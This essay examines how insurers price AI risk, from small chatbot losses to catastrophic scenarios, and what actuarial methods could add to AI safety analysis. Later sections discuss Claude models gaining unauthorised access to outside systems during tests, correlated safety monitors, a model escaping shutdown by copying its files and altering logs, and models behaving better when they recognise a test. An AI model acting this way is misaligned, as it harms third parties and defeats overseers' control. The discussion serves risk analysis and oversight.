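The Air Canada chatbot case is famous, but the loss was small. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. An airline's insurance would hardly matter for a sum that small. The case also may not involve generative AI. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the customer used it on 11 November 2022, almost three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

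An Arup employee sent criminals HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). Police had made no arrests when Dezeen covered the fraud that year. Arup doesn't appear to have said whether it recovered any of the money or whether insurance paid for any of the loss.

Wolf River Electric's AI defamation case against Google is undecided. The solar company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed a deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The complaint names customers who cancelled, including one with a $150,000 contract, which makes the case stronger than earlier AI defamation cases. But the losses it itemizes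 come to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most of the $24.7 million still needs proof.

Other courts have let claims over Google's AI proceed. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss an activist's defamation suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that a German court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI search summaries. Google said it would appeal. An order to stop costs a liability insurer much less than an award of damages.

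The largest sum by far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit and estimates a payment of about $3,100 for each of 440,490 works. Three notices of appeal followed in August, two of them about lawyers' fees. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would pay part of the settlement from its own funds. It is unclear how much insurers will contribute, if anything.

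That lawsuit was about the company downloading and keeping pirated books to train its models, not about a model malfunctioning. More such claims may follow, since Allianz Commercial counted well over 100 intellectual property lawsuits against AI developers by mid-2026.

| Case | Sum | Allianz category it fits best | Policy most likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | C$812 | Direct | Professional indemnity |
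| Arup | $25.6 million | AI-accelerated | Crime |
| Wolf River Electric | $110–210 million claimed | Direct | General liability |
| Anthropic | $1.5 billion | AI-related | Technology or intellectual property cover |

### What a quiet claims record can show

Allianz Commercial calls the confirmed losses "the tip of the iceberg". One reason it gives is that losses lag behind adoption. Actuaries allow for this lag when they estimate claims that are "incurred but not reported", meaning the harm has happened but the insurer hasn't yet heard about it.

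Fast growth makes the lag more misleading. Suppose policyholders report 20% of a year's AI claims by the end of that year, 50% by the end of the next, 80% by the end of the third and all by the end of the fourth. If AI use doubles every year, four successive years might eventually produce 100, 200, 400 and 800 claims, or 1,500 in total. At the end of the fourth year the insurer would know of only 620, or 41%, compared with about 63% if use were steady.

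That correction is large, but it would only raise $100 million to about $240 million, which is still small for the industry. There would have to be some other reason to expect billions.

Allianz's other main reason is that insurers record many AI losses under other causes. A claims handler might file Arup's loss under crime and never mention AI. In July Allianz described a large "grey area" where AI probably played a part but nobody could prove it. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo told Dyson that traditional underwriters were already paying such claims "silently".

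This argument is right about the data but weaker as a claim about cost. If a crime insurer has paid for a deepfake fraud, the payment is already in its accounts and will affect next year's premiums, however the claim was labelled. Better labels would move losses from the ordinary crime total to the AI total. They would still be useful, because an insurer can't charge heavy users of AI more unless it knows which claims AI caused.

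The most important gap in the record concerns rare events. Businesses have used generative AI widely for about four years, and no failure of a shared model has yet brought thousands of claims. If such a failure had the same probability every year, four years without one would rule out only annual probabilities above 53%, with 95% confidence. The record is consistent with both a 1-in-5-year event and a 1-in-5,000-year event, so it neither supports nor refutes the warnings about accumulation.

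The loss record so far is more informative about everyday mistakes. Enough companies now use AI that a sharp rise in ordinary errors should have begun to appear in some line of business, even if the claims weren't labelled as AI losses. Cyber claims had not become more frequent in the main markets, and Allianz, which has good reason to look for AI claims, has found few.

### From claims to a premium

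In its simplest form, the price of a policy is:

premium = expected frequency × expected severity + expenses + charge for capital

If an insurer covers 1,000 accountancy firms and 2% of them claim each year at an average cost of $200,000, expected claims are $4,000 per firm. If expenses are $1,500 per firm and investors need $500 for the capital they put at risk, the premium is $6,000.

The insurer has to estimate the 2% rate from past claims. It gets about 20 claims a year, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1.2% and 3.1%. Based on one year's data, the right charge for claims could therefore be anywhere from $2,400 to $6,200. Insurers normally narrow the range by adding more years of data.

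With AI, the older claims may come from a product that no longer exists. If the firms' software supplier replaces its model every six months, the insurer has about ten claims for each version, and the range widens to between $1,900 and $7,400. Many of those claims will arrive after the version is out of use. A new model may make fewer mistakes, but clients may then trust it with harder work and check it less, so the insurer can't be sure whether claims will rise or fall.

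Actuaries typically handle thin data with credibility weighting. Under one common rule, an insurer relies fully on its own record only once it has 1,082 claims, which gives it a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true frequency. With fewer, the weight on its own record is the square root of the fraction of 1,082 claims it has, so 20 claims get a weight of 14% and 10 get 10%. The rest of the estimate comes from a similar risk with more data, such as mistakes by accountants who didn't use AI. This works well only if AI errors are about as common and as costly as human ones, as Chubb expects.

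Severity is harder to estimate than frequency. A million claims the size of Air Canada's would cost less than the Anthropic settlement, so the average cost of past claims depends almost entirely on whether a very large one has happened yet.

Law firm Fasken's *Insurers could pull back from AI coverage* (2025) gives more reasons why AI risk is hard to price. AI models are hard to audit, and responsibility for a mistake can be spread among the developer, the company that adapted the model and the company that used it. Fasken also argues that traditional actuarial models aren't designed for one failure that hits thousands of policyholders. That is true of the frequency and severity terms, which describe an average year, but insurers have priced correlated hurricane losses for decades through catastrophe models and the charge for capital. They could do the same for AI if they knew how likely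 the failure was and which clients it would affect.

### Three AI losses against Berliner's criteria

Being hard to price is only one reason a risk can be uninsurable. In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed nine criteria of insurability, which insurance economists still use. The first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market and the last two concern society. Berliner set no numerical thresholds, so the answers in the table are judgements.

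| Criterion | One company's chatbot error | Failure of a shared model | Developer's liability for mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are random and independent | Mostly | No | Doubtful |
| The largest possible loss is bearable | Yes | Only with low limits | Only with low limits |
| The average loss per event is moderate | Yes | No | No |
| Events are frequent enough to measure | Increasingly | No | No |
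| The client knows little that the insurer doesn't | Partly | Partly | No |
| The premium is adequate and affordable | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The limits are high enough for buyers | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Cover is acceptable to society | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| The law allows it | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |

A chatbot error is a fairly ordinary insurable risk. The difficulty is that the client knows how carefully it tested the chatbot, and the insurer mostly doesn't. Careless companies have more reason to buy the cover, and any company has less reason to be careful once it is insured. Insurers deal with the same problem in other kinds of insurance through inspections and deductibles.

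A shared-model failure fits the actuarial criteria poorly because the claims arrive together. The cost of holding enough capital to pay them all at once raises the premium to several times the expected claims, as in the earlier example of 10,000 firms, and few clients would pay that much.

If a court held an AI developer liable for 10,000 deaths at $5 million each, the developer would owe $50 billion. If the yearly probability of this were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $50 million a year. To be able to pay the claim, an insurer would also need about $50 billion available. At the 8% return investors wanted in the earlier example, holding that capital would cost $4 billion a year, or 80 times the expected loss. A global reinsurer could charge less because some of the same capital could back other risks, but the cost of capital would still make up most of the price.

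This makes the missing probability less of an obstacle than it appears. If the probability were 1 in 10,000, the expected cost would fall to $5 million a year, but the charge for capital would barely change. More precise forecasts of disaster would therefore do little to make full cover affordable.

Insurers face a more serious information problem here than with a chatbot, because the developer has studied its own models, including unreleased ones, and decides how much to test them before a launch. An insurer could reasonably doubt that a disaster after a rushed launch was random. Many legal systems also forbid insurance for deliberate wrongdoing, and people may object to cover that makes a developer less afraid of causing deaths.

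All three risks become insurable if the limit is low enough, so it is useful to ask how much of a given AI loss insurers are willing to take. With a $50 million limit, the mass-casualty policy has an expected cost of $50,000 a year, and no outcome could threaten a large insurer. Insurers already cover satellites and terrorism, which also fail some of Berliner's tests.

### Testing the model when there are no claims

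Specialist AI insurers try to make up for the missing claims record by running tests. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, reports that insurers often underwrite AI policies by using simulations to estimate how likely the system is to make errors.

The products differ in what they insure. Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models. Armilla began with a warranty on a model's performance, for which a test result is a natural benchmark because it gives both sides a figure the model must meet. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which Rune Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, co-founded with backing from the Lloyd's market, ties its cover to audits of AI agents. Testudo covers companies whose generative AI harms others. It also tracks lawsuits, which add to the information from tests by showing which of a model's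 mistakes people sue over.

An insurer pricing the risk of a client's chatbot might run 10,000 simulated conversations and find 200 wrong answers, or 2%. The true rate for conversations of that kind would almost certainly be between 1.7% and 2.3%. The insurer would learn more about errors in a day than it would from decades of claims. Testing also suits short-lived models, because the insurer can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

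The insurer still has to estimate how many errors will lead to claims. If the chatbot has a million conversations a year, it will give about 20,000 wrong answers. If one in 10,000 of those leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000, the insurer should expect to pay $100,000 a year. If one in 1,000 does, it should expect to pay $1 million. The price is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten even though the test measured the error rate, and only experience with real claims can reduce that uncertainty.

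Tests also measure rare failures poorly. If none of the 10,000 conversations contained dangerous medical advice, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. Testers often find such failures when they search for them deliberately, but this shows only that the failures are possible, not how often customers will encounter them.

An insurer also learns little about accumulation from testing one client's system. If it tests a single agent, it can misjudge a team of them, as the experiments on cheating agents suggest. Even if it tested the whole team, it would still need to know how many of its other clients used the same model.

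### How much cover developers can buy

Munich Re's policy covers up to $50 million, which is a lot for a company worried about its customer-service chatbot but very little for a leading developer. The Anthropic settlement was 30 times that amount.

Large companies stack policies from several insurers to reach higher limits. Semafor reported that OpenAI had arranged as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, but its sources disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one case.

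Lewin-Smith told the Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from the impression of unmet demand, but the publicly known limits support his claim that cover is scarce. His claim about what developers would buy is harder to check, because a company that wants billions of dollars of cover at one price may want none at the price an insurer would need to charge. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance broking business, agreed that there was too little capacity but said this was changing. Some industry officials want the American government to provide a backstop.

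Ordinary businesses also have little specialist cover so far. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still silent, meaning that it is covered by policies that do not mention AI. The few policies that name AI and charge for it matter for pricing because their insurers will be the first to find out how many claims follow from a given error rate.

The Journal notes that developers also buy small policies to reassure investors and regulators, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the system and is willing to bear some of the risk. This is useful evidence about everyday errors but much weaker evidence about disasters, because an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no financial reason to find out whether the damage could reach $50 billion.

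## What do actuarial methods add to the study of catastrophic AI risk?

Insurers may have little financial reason to study the largest AI disasters, but the people who do study them could use insurers' methods. Most researchers on catastrophic AI risk come from computer science, philosophy or security. They typically estimate the chance of human extinction, list threats, or test AI models for dangerous abilities. Actuaries start from a narrower question, whether a company could pay for its worst years. Some of their techniques for answering it don't need a long record of past claims.

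### Several probabilities instead of one

"P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities to get about 5% by 2070, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The two estimates cover different periods, and both include some outcomes that people would survive.

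An exceedance curve would avoid some of this confusion, because every point on it needs a size of loss and a period. It would also reveal disagreements that p(doom) hides. Suppose two researchers give these probabilities for AI disasters in the next ten years:

| Deaths | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 20% | 2% |
| At least 1 million | 5% | 1.5% |
| At least 1 billion | 1% | 1% |

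The two researchers agree on the bottom row, so they have much the same p(doom). But if an AI disaster killed 1,000 people, the first researcher would put the chance of it killing a billion at 5%, and the second would put it at 50%. The first expects society to get warnings and learn from them. The second thinks society could easily get no chance to learn from its first serious disaster, and so wants strict precautions before anything has gone wrong.

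Some researchers reject actuarial thinking mainly because of the second view. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error", and insurers learn mostly by trial and error.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also criticizes the single number, but on the grounds that human extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Those deaths would dominate an exceedance curve but don't count towards the probability of extinction.

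The curve is hard to draw. The lower end could come from recorded incidents, but someone would have to extrapolate to reach the upper end. Suppose ten AI incidents a year cost at least $10 million each. If every tenfold increase in size makes incidents ten times rarer, an incident costing at least $10 billion should happen about once in 100 years. If it makes them only five times rarer, one should happen about every 12 or 13 years. A few years of small incidents can't settle which rate is right. The extrapolation also assumes that large disasters have the same causes as small ones, but a model escaping human control differs from a chatbot error in more than size.

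Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used humanity's 200,000-year survival record to calculate in 2019 that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If it were higher, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. AI has no comparable record, so for now an exceedance curve is mainly a better way than p(doom) for people to state their judgements.

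### What the safeguards have in common

Studies of catastrophic AI risk often list dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose paper Swiss Re cited in a footnote, sort them into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AI. But the LSE economist Danielsson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that "a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis". In his lecture slides, he reduces the usual worries about AI in finance to a few underlying weaknesses, including the reliance of many institutions on the same few models.

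Bean and Hall surveyed senior actuaries and risk officers about which risks would do the most harm in combination, and the respondents ranked cyber events together with AI first.

Danielsson's best example is financial supervisors, who are supposed to notice dangers that no single bank can see. If they use the same AI model as the banks, they will miss whatever the banks miss, and may take their agreement with the banks as evidence that the financial system is safe.

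AI developers have a similar problem with their own safeguards. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 10% of a model's dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1%. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the share is:

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%

So a developer that assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than five. Engineers know this problem from industrial accidents. *Reimagining history* (2017), a Lloyd's report written with the catastrophe-modelling company RMS, notes that the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster breached at least eight defensive barriers, which human error had made less independent than they looked.

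In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The first scan doesn't seem to depend much on Claude's judgement, but the review does, and a Claude model reviewing a transcript might overlook the same things that another Claude model overlooked when it acted.

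This technique transfers well. Insurers struggle to map dependencies because they don't know which AI models their clients use, whereas a developer knows what its own safeguards run on. The developer can also measure how often its monitors miss the same violations. If it planted 1,000 violations and two monitors each missed 100, independent monitors would have about 10 misses in common. Having 55 in common would indicate the correlation in the example above.

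### Working backwards from ruin

Lloyd's compulsory scenarios are stress tests, in which insurers start from a disaster and work out the loss. In a reverse stress test, an insurer assumes it has failed and looks for events that could have caused the failure. British regulators introduced the requirement for banks and insurers after the 2008 financial crisis. The exercise is good for finding combinations of problems that each look tolerable alone.

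AI developers mostly work forwards, describing ways a model could cause a catastrophe and then testing whether it could carry them out. This works only if the list of ways is complete, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the formal claim that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient".

A reverse test might begin with a developer that can no longer shut down one of its models. This would happen only if a copy were running on computers the developer doesn't control and nobody had stopped the copying in time. Staff would then ask who can export the model's files, which logs would show it, and whether one person or AI agent could both export the files and alter the logs.

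The RAND study was in effect a reverse stress test, since it started from extinction and worked backward to possible causes. It also shows how much the results of such a test depend on the analysts' assumptions. RAND considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. Breakthrough Journal reasonably questions why an AI that could commandeer factories for this couldn't also use them to make more warheads. Extinction is also a very late point to start from. An insurer is ruined when it can't pay its claims, long before it has lost everything, and AI researchers would probably also learn more by starting from an earlier kind of failure.

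The damage from a cyber attack depends on its timing as well as its size. Danielsson argues that an attack the financial system could absorb on a calm day might turn a crisis into a disaster. Suppose a serious attack on payments happens once a year and markets are under severe stress 5% of the time. If the timing is random, an attack will coincide with stress about once in 20 years. But attackers can see when markets are in trouble, and a patient attacker could time every attack for those periods. A test that assumes an average day would understate this risk.

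No company can run a test like that alone. *New report urges insurers to drive co-ordinated governance against financial system vulnerabilities* (2025), from the Cambridge institute CISL, calls for insurers, banks and regulators to run joint stress tests for climate risk. AI would need something similar.

Stress tests have a further weakness with AI because an AI system, unlike a hurricane, could change its behaviour in response to the test. Danielsson warns that a bank's AI could adjust its portfolio to pass a regulator's stress test without changing the underlying risk. An AI model under test could similarly behave better whenever it recognised the test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

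### Near misses, and how they could have been worse

After an accident, investigators usually ask how people could have prevented it. *Reimagining history* recommends also asking how it could have been worse, which it calls a downward counterfactual. Gordon Woo of RMS, who co-wrote it, had already made the case to actuaries in a journal article, *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2017). Actuaries treat past losses as fixed, even though events could have gone differently.

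In September 2004 Hurricane Ivan was heading for New Orleans, and at one stage forecasters gave it a 25% chance of hitting the city as an extreme storm. It turned away, so an insurer could learn little about New Orleans from its Ivan claims alone. Modelling an extreme storm hitting the city would have shown the insurer a loss like the one Katrina caused a year later.

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 is a closer parallel to AI. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and a researcher found a "kill switch" that stopped its spread. RMS's *Reimagining history* (2017), a short article on the study, suggests that the global loss might have been ten times as large if the attack had come before the fix.

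The method is most useful where near misses are common and disasters are rare. In its simplest form, Lloyd's adds up the following for each type of near miss:

frequency of the near miss × probability that it turns into a loss above the chosen size

Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam had come loose on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures, and the loss was serious on almost 10%. If one in ten serious cases caused critical damage, NASA should have expected to lose about one mission in 100. Making that estimate would have required studying accidents that didn't happen, which organisations seldom make the effort to do.

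AI researchers already collect incidents, but most write-ups concentrate on what happened and why. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents are good candidates for analysis beyond those two questions. All four happened during tests from the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

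This could have been worse in several ways. Claude might have broken into a software supplier and exposed its customers too. The test might have rewarded destroying data instead of gaining access. A more capable model might have gone further in the months before anyone noticed.

Suppose that testing errors across the industry lead to four such break-ins a year, that one in 20 reaches a supplier with many customers, and that one in 50 of those causes at least $1 billion in damage. The yearly frequency is then 4 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.004, or about once in 250 years. Only the first number is supported by any evidence. If each of the other two could be three times as high or a third as high, the frequency could be anywhere from once in 28 years to once in 2,250.

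An AI developer, though, could narrow that range by rerunning incidents, which is impossible with hurricanes. After an airliner ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, American investigators used flight simulators to see whether it could have reached an airport. All four attempts to return to the nearest runway at LaGuardia succeeded, but a run with a 35-second delay ended in a crash. Anthropic could rerun its incidents thousands of times in a sealed copy of the network, changing the target, the task or the model. The models already believed, or at least had been told, that they were in a simulation, so the copy would reproduce their original situation unusually well.

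The same approach could help with safeguards that fail without any visible harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. Contractors are presumably much less likely than the general public to include a would-be terrorist, so an analyst would ask what might have happened if the same mistake had affected ordinary users.

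Counterfactuals have one serious limitation. *Reimagining history* maintains that most events have already happened, almost happened or might have happened before. That assumption is sensible for storms and oil tankers but much less safe for a technology whose abilities change every few months, since a future model may fail in a way that no existing model could.

### Putting capital behind an estimate

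Researchers who publish a p(doom), their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, don't risk any money on it. But a European insurer that estimates its 1-in-200-year loss at $10 billion must hold enough capital to cover that loss, and its shareholders are the first to lose money if the estimate is wrong.

AI developers have a partial substitute in their safety policies, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit them to stronger precautions once a model reaches one. But a developer usually decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. However, it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for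 AI that speeds up AI research. An insurer that misjudged its required capital in the same way would have to raise more money.

A lack of data is not a good reason to refuse to give an estimate. When European supervisors set the standard capital rules for natural catastrophes, they acknowledged that a few decades of losses weren't enough to establish a 1-in-200-year loss for any peril, so they relied heavily on expert judgement.

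A stronger objection is that requiring companies to hold capital against their estimated losses gives them a reason to underestimate those losses. If an AI developer had to hold capital equal to its tail loss, and investors wanted a return of 8% a year, reporting a tail loss of $10 billion instead of $20 billion would save it $800 million a year. Insurers have the same incentive, which is why European law requires a supervisor's approval before an insurer can use its own model to set its capital. The insurer must also use the model in running its business, so it can't easily keep one set of estimates for the regulator and another for itself. No supervisor currently has comparable powers over AI developers' estimates.

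Holding capital also works only for losses a company could pay. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a developer has little more to fear from a trillion-dollar liability than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. The 1-in-200 rule excludes rarer losses, however large. Holding capital would therefore help most with disasters that cost billions of dollars and do almost nothing about extinction.

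### The precedent of *Planetary Solvency*

Actuaries have already tried to apply the concept of solvency to the Earth. In January 2025, Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter published *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report on climate change and the loss of nature. It treats the Earth as something society depends on to meet its obligations, and examines whether the Earth can continue to support people and their economies. Sandy Trust, the lead author, explains in a blog post, *Finding our balance with nature* (2025), that nobody needed to worry about this while human activity was too small to affect the Earth as a whole.

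Its best-known finding, which the IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* web page repeats, is that the world could lose 50% of its GDP between 2070 and 2090 without immediate action. Many economists' models have produced far smaller estimates. The actuaries answer that such models tend to leave out tipping points, mass migration and conflict because these are hard to quantify. Leaving a danger out of a model has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

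That argument applies directly to AI. But *Planetary Solvency* uses the language of solvency more than the calculations behind it. The IFoA's summary says the world "could" lose half its GDP but gives no probability, so the figure can't go on an exceedance curve, and nobody holds capital against it. AI researchers also have no agreed measure to relate damage to, as climate scientists do with temperature.

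The report was well received, though largely by people close to it. The British Government Actuary's Department, where one of the co-authors worked, publicised it in *Actuaries highlight the increasing risk of Planetary Insolvency*. In Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan*, Sir David King, who chairs a group of climate experts, urged policymakers to carry out a recovery plan. The IFoA followed the report with *Tipping into the wild unknown* (2026), written with Anglia Ruskin University, which also covers biodiversity loss and geopolitical conflict. This interest shows that an actuarial body can get attention for a global risk outside its usual business, but not that governments have changed their policies as a result.

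### What an actuary would ask an AI developer

Anthropic's August report is more systematic than most discussions of catastrophic AI risk. It uses an argument built from numbered claims to assess misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. But it mostly expresses likelihoods in words rather than numbers. It says, for example, that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally without Anthropic noticing is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

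An actuary would want numbers. Suppose "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means between 55% and 75%. If such misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless somebody stopped it, the chance of catastrophe is between 0.25% and 2.25%, or between 1 in 400 and 1 in 44. An insurer with a 1 in 400 risk of ruin in a single year would comfortably meet the European standard, but at 1 in 44 it would fail badly, even though the same words describe both risks.

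Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but readers can't tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Even a rough numerical range would have helped, although Anthropic could fairly reply that numbers would look more precise than the evidence justifies.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

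The last point would trouble an actuary most. Before relying on a model of hurricane losses, an insurer checks whether the model would have estimated high losses for past years when losses were high. If Anthropic's methods would have rated the risk low even if it were high, the rating is little evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic could test this by deliberately training a misaligned model and having staff assess it without knowing which model it is. Its report draws on experiments with adversarial training, so part of this work has been done.

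An actuary would also ask about dangers missing from the list. British insurance supervisors call these "events not in data" and expect insurers to allow for them when estimating future claims. The allowance is usually crude, perhaps a percentage added to the modelled losses, but it prevents a company from assuming that only the dangers it has thought of can happen.

An insurer can't veto its auditor's opinion, but Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR, or to redact any of it. The review was fairly brief and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it has blocked other reviews. METR had much more access for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could still remove non-public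 information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

Outside review has already had some effect. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then issued a second review that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. This kind of correction is useful, but it relies on the developer's cooperation.

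### Would premiums make developers safer?

Some people hope insurers could do this checking themselves and charge careless developers more. The founders of AIUC, which ties insurance for AI agents to audits, support this idea with historical examples. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company inspected houses in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and American insurers later paid for laboratories that tested electrical equipment and for crash tests of cars. An insurer has to pay for accidents, so it has a reason to find out what prevents them.

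AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. A company that sells an AI agent has to pass an audit and technical tests to be certified. If the agent's expected claims are $100,000 a year and the required safeguards would halve them, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $50,000, and the company would gain if the safeguards cost less than the premium cut.

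Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the incentive or the ability to make their clients safer. Research into which safeguards work is expensive, and an insurer that pays for it can't easily stop its competitors from copying the results. It may be cheaper to raise prices, lower limits or exclude the risk. Insurers can also profit from greater danger, because people buy more insurance and pay more for it.

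For years cyber insurers relied mainly on questionnaires that clients filled in themselves, and they had little evidence on which security measures reduced claims. They also didn't always learn from the claims they paid. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers who manage the response to a breach often discourage investigators from writing detailed reports, because opponents might obtain them in a lawsuit. AI developers would have the same reason to avoid detailed written reports of their worst incidents.

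Defenders of the idea can cite how insurers responded when ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. Insurers raised prices, and many refused clients without basic protections such as a second login step. Currat and colleagues credit better security at insured firms for the recent stability of claims. But it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from insurers, since companies had their own reasons to fear ransomware. Competition has also pushed cyber insurance prices down since then, and a client that dislikes one insurer's demands can more easily find another.

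The cap on an insurer's payout creates a bigger problem for catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer has $50 million of cover and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. A safeguard that halved the chance would save society $25 million a year on average but save the insurer only $25,000. If the safeguard costs $1 million a year, it is well worth having, but the insurer could not afford a discount large enough to pay for it. AIUC-1 includes requirements against helping with weapons of mass destruction, but an insurer has very little financial reason to enforce them. Customers might do more if large companies refused to buy AI agents without a certificate.

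To strengthen the incentive, law professor Gabriel Weil argues in a 2024 paper that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for that risk. If an accident cost $1 million but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of the catastrophe was $100 million, and the developer could owe that as well. This would turn near misses into real losses, which insurers would have to price. It would also require a court to settle on the probability, and experts for each side would give very different estimates.

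Even a well-designed premium can influence a model only through its developer. Danielsson describes the same difficulty in banking, where a supervisor has to control the bank and the bank has to control its AI. Higher premiums can give a developer a reason to use existing safeguards. If nobody yet knows how to make a particular model safe, the developer can only pay the premium or delay the release.

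## Which AI catastrophes fall outside what insurance can cover?

Some AI disasters would cost more than developers and their insurers could pay. Others would leave nobody with a valid claim, or nobody to pay it. Under several proposals, governments and investors would supply more money for disasters that are too expensive, but this would not help with harms that never lead to a claim.

### Losses larger than the insurers

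The world's reinsurers had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon. The payments attack that Lloyd's modelled would cost $3.5 trillion on average, almost five times as much. The extreme version of the attack would cost $16 trillion, and the worst pandemic in the same series would cost $41.7 trillion.

The comparison is rough because the Lloyd's figures measure lost GDP, and insurance would pay for only a small part of that. But reinsurers couldn't commit all their capital to AI losses, since the same money backs their coverage for hurricanes and earthquakes. If they could risk a tenth of it on AI, that would be about $72 billion, or 2% of the average loss from the payments attack.

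*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which staff at the AI insurer AIUC wrote with other insurers, brokers and researchers, puts the limit of private insurance lower still. It estimates that a disaster costing the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, which is consistent with the roughly $43 billion they paid for Hurricane Katrina. It places what it calls "societal-scale risks", such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an engineered pandemic, well above that level. It puts the direct, health-related losses from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone.

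Direct damage can also be the smaller part of a catastrophe's total cost. The paper cites estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for lost lives. Frightened consumers caused much of the rest. Insurers made the losses worse by withdrawing terrorism cover, which airlines needed to fly and developers needed to get loans for large buildings. AI cover could disappear in the same way after an AI catastrophe, even for businesses that had nothing to do with it.

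### Why limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful

A company that can't pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this with a simple model. A person with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 liability can lose only $30,000, and so treats the liability as if it were $30,000. Likewise, a utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

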